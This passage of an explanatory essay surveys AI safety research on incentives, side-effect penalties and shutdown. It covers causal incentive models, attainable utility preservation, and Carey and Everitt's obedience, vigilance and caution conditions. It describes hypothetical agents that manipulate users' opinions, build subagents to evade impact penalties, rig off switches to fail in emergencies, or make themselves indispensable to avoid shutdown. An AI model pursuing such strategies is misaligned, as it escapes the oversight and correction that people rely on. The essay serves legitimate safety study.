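To score a match against an opponent with a mace, the algorithm must predict how much a player would spend if they had learned about maces without overrating them. The data contain no such player, so both explanations of spending fit every match. An algorithm that learns the second explanation will keep choosing opponents with maces, just as it would have without the safeguard.

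Armstrong and Gorman describe the problem using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If half of new players face each weapon, ranking and skill share one bit of information in the mace version, because knowing either one determines the other. They share none in the first version, where every player learns the same thing. When two variables share information, the one the designers left alone can stand in for the one they replaced. Armstrong and Gorman expect this to be common. An algorithm that had never seen players' rankings would detect that players who learn about maces tend to spend a lot. Adding the rankings and then holding them fixed would probably weaken that association, but there is no general reason to expect it to disappear.

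In a real game, a few players might lose to the mace and keep their original ranking, but they would be unusual. One might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks and doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are. An algorithm that relied on such cases would choose everybody's opponents based on what the artist did.

The designers could try to fill the gap with an experiment, for example by letting players lose to a mace and then convincing them that it is no better than a sword. But a player's ranking and skill both include judgements about swords and maces, so it is hard to change one without changing the other. Armstrong's earlier design for the detonator avoids this problem because its counterfactual concerns a random future event, which shares no information with anything the agent does beforehand. Designers can add such an event to an off switch or an oracle, but a player's opinions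 have no such event built in.

### Side effect or manipulation?

Everitt replied that a control incentive covers only what the agent would use to gain more utility, not side effects. To make this clearer, Everitt and colleagues changed the term to "instrumental control incentive".

Armstrong answered that the danger was worse than a side effect, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt agreed that there might be subtleties.

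Everitt and Armstrong were describing different failures. Everitt's definition uses the true causal model. If ranking really determines spending, the mace scores 5 and the algorithm has no reason to prefer it. Armstrong's algorithm has learned a false model, which gives it an incentive to control the player's skill, which nobody protected. The designers' diagram would show no path to utility through the player's ranking, yet the algorithm would distort that ranking just as much.

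Holtman responded by also protecting the player's knowledge of the game, predicting purchases from the original knowledge and ranking. Both matches would then get the same score under either explanation of spending. But a match can raise spending in other ways. For example, an opponent who was sure to win and steal all the player's possessions would increase sales, because the player would have to replace some of them. Each extra variable the designers protect makes the algorithm worse at raising sales. Holtman observed that designers who want to go that far could more easily choose opponents at random.

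Holtman also gave an example where the original safeguard works. A recommender suggests up to five posts in a row, and the user leaves the first time they don't click. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on the first panda post with probability 0.4. After clicking on one panda post, the user becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

| | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with original opinions |
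|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary recommender shows pandas, and one that scores posts by the user's original opinions shows cats. The second avoids harm because a harmless post gets the best score. If every available post changed the user's opinions, the recommender would change them whichever post it chose. It also needs a model of each user's original opinions. Learning this model from only one post per user would keep earlier posts from distorting it, but Holtman notes that this would leave much less training data.

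### Penalising change

Since removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects, a designer might instead penalise the agent for causing change. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes one such penalty, called attainable utility preservation. The idea is that a harmful action usually interferes with many goals at once, as breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet.

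The agent has a reward function R for its task and a set of auxiliary reward functions R<sub>i</sub>, which may be random. Let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the total reward it could expect from R<sub>i</sub> if it took action a in state s and then did its best to maximise R<sub>i</sub>, with later rewards counting slightly less. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. At each step, the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| / Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

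where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grids, where possible harms included wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person and disabling the agent's off switch. An ordinary agent failed three of the tests, while an agent using the full version of their method passed all five. They normally used 30 random auxiliary rewards, but found that five were enough. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended the method to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. There, a single random auxiliary reward was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects.

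The effect of a penalty on change depends heavily on the baseline for comparison. An agent that lost reward for any departure from the starting state stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person. Another agent, penalized for departures from how the world would have been if it had never acted, rescued a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems. It also partly answers the objection that a penalty on change gives the agent a reason to keep people where they are, because the agent loses no reward by letting someone leave who would have left anyway.

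Turner and colleagues penalise increases in ability as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. But a comparison over a single step can miss most of the effect. In one example, the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent remains switched on, and each step's reward counts for 0.996 times as much as the previous step's. The penalty for disabling the off switch is only 1, before scaling, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would give a penalty of 250. The successful version therefore simulates several steps of inaction before comparing the results.

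### Building a helper to avoid the penalty

This penalty is itself an expectation constraint, because Q<sub>i</sub> is an average. An action would incur no penalty if, for every auxiliary reward, it had an even chance of doubling the amount the agent could obtain or reducing it to zero.

Armstrong found a more general way to avoid the penalty. The agent builds a second robot, or subagent, which watches it. If the agent starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the agent's expected reward the same as before. Otherwise, the subagent pursues the main task without restriction.

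Suppose the agent could get 10 from an auxiliary reward on its own. Building a powerful, obedient helper might raise this to 50, and the agent would be penalized for the change of 40. If the agent programs the helper to obstruct it whenever it pursues that reward, the figure stays at 10 and there is no penalty. The agent never pursues the reward, so the helper can act freely. From then on the agent does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under the step-by-step baseline.

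Armstrong illustrated a similar problem under the other baseline, which compares the world with how it would have been had the agent never acted. In one grid, the main task is to get a robot onto a blue button, and the only auxiliary reward is for getting a robot onto a red button. The agent starts eight steps from the red button and is penalized whenever it moves closer. To avoid the penalty, it must take a 28-step route to the blue button. A subagent can take a direct route of 9 steps, so the agent does better to build one if this takes fewer than 19 steps. The subagent's route passes close to the red button, but this incurs no penalty as long as the subagent would refuse an order to step onto the button, because the agent would still have to walk the eight steps there itself. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to give up control over the subagent.

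Including the subagent's abilities in the penalty would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong pointed out that a boulder rolling towards the blue button would work just as well as a subagent, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could do if it chose to.

Some versions of the penalty are harder to avoid. Suppose the agent has the only pair of legs and must give them to the subagent. A penalty for losing abilities can prevent this if the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, because without legs it could no longer reach the red button. Under the step-by-step baseline, which did best in the five grids, a subagent can neutralise penalties for both gains and losses. The problem couldn't arise in those grids because the agents could only move, push things or wait.

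Turner accepted that the measure could stop reflecting the agent's real power and proposed using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. A subagent that kept the agent's measured ability low would then also limit the agent's real ability to do the task.

Armstrong found a way around this too. Suppose the subagent takes N steps to build. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one step if finished on time, and to start work immediately if finished one step late. Continuing to build and pausing for a step then give the same expected reward, so building incurs no penalty. Armstrong traced the problem to the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, and Turner largely agreed. Another critic objected that Turner's revised penalty no longer prevents side effects at all, because an agent can break a vase without getting better at its task.

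*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of the original penalty as the fourth of its five ranked objectives, just above the ordinary task. It deals with subagents by requiring the agent to pass on all five objectives to any agent it creates, but this wouldn't stop the agent from using a boulder.

Its penalty, like the objective that protects the off switch, compares the expected value of a quantity after the agent acts with its expected value if the agent does nothing. Both therefore allow the agent to change outcomes in individual cases as long as the expected value stays the same. Suppose an off switch has a 10% chance of failing at random, and 10% of cases turn into emergencies. If the agent arranged for the switch to fail in exactly those cases, the switch would still work 90% of the time, so the value of the objective that protects it would not change.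 The highest-ranked objective makes the agent wait for people's approval, so they might prevent this, but only if they understood what they were approving.

### What designers still need to know

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the causal proposals also require designers to divide the world into variables, decide which are delicate, and observe the delicate ones at least in part. Deciding which variables are delicate is a moral decision, and observing them is hard when they are something like a person's beliefs. In the game example, the designers correctly identified the player's ranking as delicate, but their safeguard failed because they hadn't considered the player's skill.

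Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduces the impact incentive, which an agent has on a variable if it tends to influence that variable, whether as a means to more utility or as a side effect. The recommender that radicalises users because they find the content interesting has an impact incentive on their opinions, even though it has no instrumental control incentive. As with other incentives, designers can sometimes rule out an impact incentive from the causal graph alone.

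Carey concludes that causal models have made safety problems more precise and clarified how proposals are related, but that few researchers have used them in practice. Path-specific objectives, for example, require either the agent's own causal model or knowledge of how people's preferences would develop naturally. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that sufficiently adaptable agents have a causal model. Carey replies that real systems can't adapt to every change, and that their knowledge may be spread across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it. Measuring the strength of an incentive is harder still, because it requires cross-world comparisons whose results even an agent with a good causal model may not know.

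All these arguments also assume that a trained system pursues the objective its designers chose. Turner later argued that rewards reinforce some of a system's internal computations during training rather than specify its goals. If so, removing an incentive from the objective changes what training reinforces but doesn't determine what the system ends up pursuing. In Krueger and colleagues' prediction test, for example, programs trained to reduce only their present error still learned to influence later numbers.

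### What human control requires

Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts only where they help. Carey and Everitt took this approach to shutdown. They define human control by how the agent behaves, so their definition applies whether or not the agent maximises anything. In their example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window after the user tells it to shut down.

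Let U be the person's true utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt's definition has three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent and any subagents always shut down if the person requests it, so P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off with it.
- Caution: the person's expected utility if the agent shuts down is at least neutral, so E[U | do(shutdown)] ≥ 0.

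The third condition is there because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that nobody would want to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that the person's expected utility is at least 0 if the agent meets all three conditions. The person requests a shutdown whenever they would expect to be better off with one, and the agent obeys. Otherwise, they expect to do at least as well by letting it continue. Their expected utility is therefore at least what a shutdown would give them, which averages at least 0.

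The first two conditions also protect people who change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove that these conditions hold exactly when the person is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as they would with a shutdown, even if their values and behaviour change, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant. An agent that only works out when it ought to stop may not offer this guarantee. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but still shuts down whenever the user would really want it to. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

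An agent that is indifferent to its off switch may let the switch decay or leave people uninformed, so it can fail the first two conditions. Even an agent that meets all three has considerable freedom. Carey and Everitt note that it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as those people still expected to be better off than if it were shut down.

Caution also constrains only the average outcome of shutdown. Suppose shutdown would leave people at 10 in 90% of cases, but the agent has made itself indispensable in the other 10%, where shutdown would leave them at −50. The average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the agent counts as cautious. In the bad cases, people would still tolerate anything better than −50 rather than switch it off.

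Carey and Everitt suggest building an agent that does its task while meeting these three conditions. The main difficulty is that vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility, and designers who could specify that would have much less need for an off switch. Approximations might help. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits before a person approves it, and interpretability tools could detect lies. For caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation, which would bring back the problem of subagents. Obedience doesn't depend on the person's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Shutdown is hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network, where switching it off suddenly could be dangerous, or for one that has delegated its work to other agents. Carey's thesis adds that researchers still need a theory of how to give an AI system an incentive to tell people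 everything they need to know to stay vigilant.
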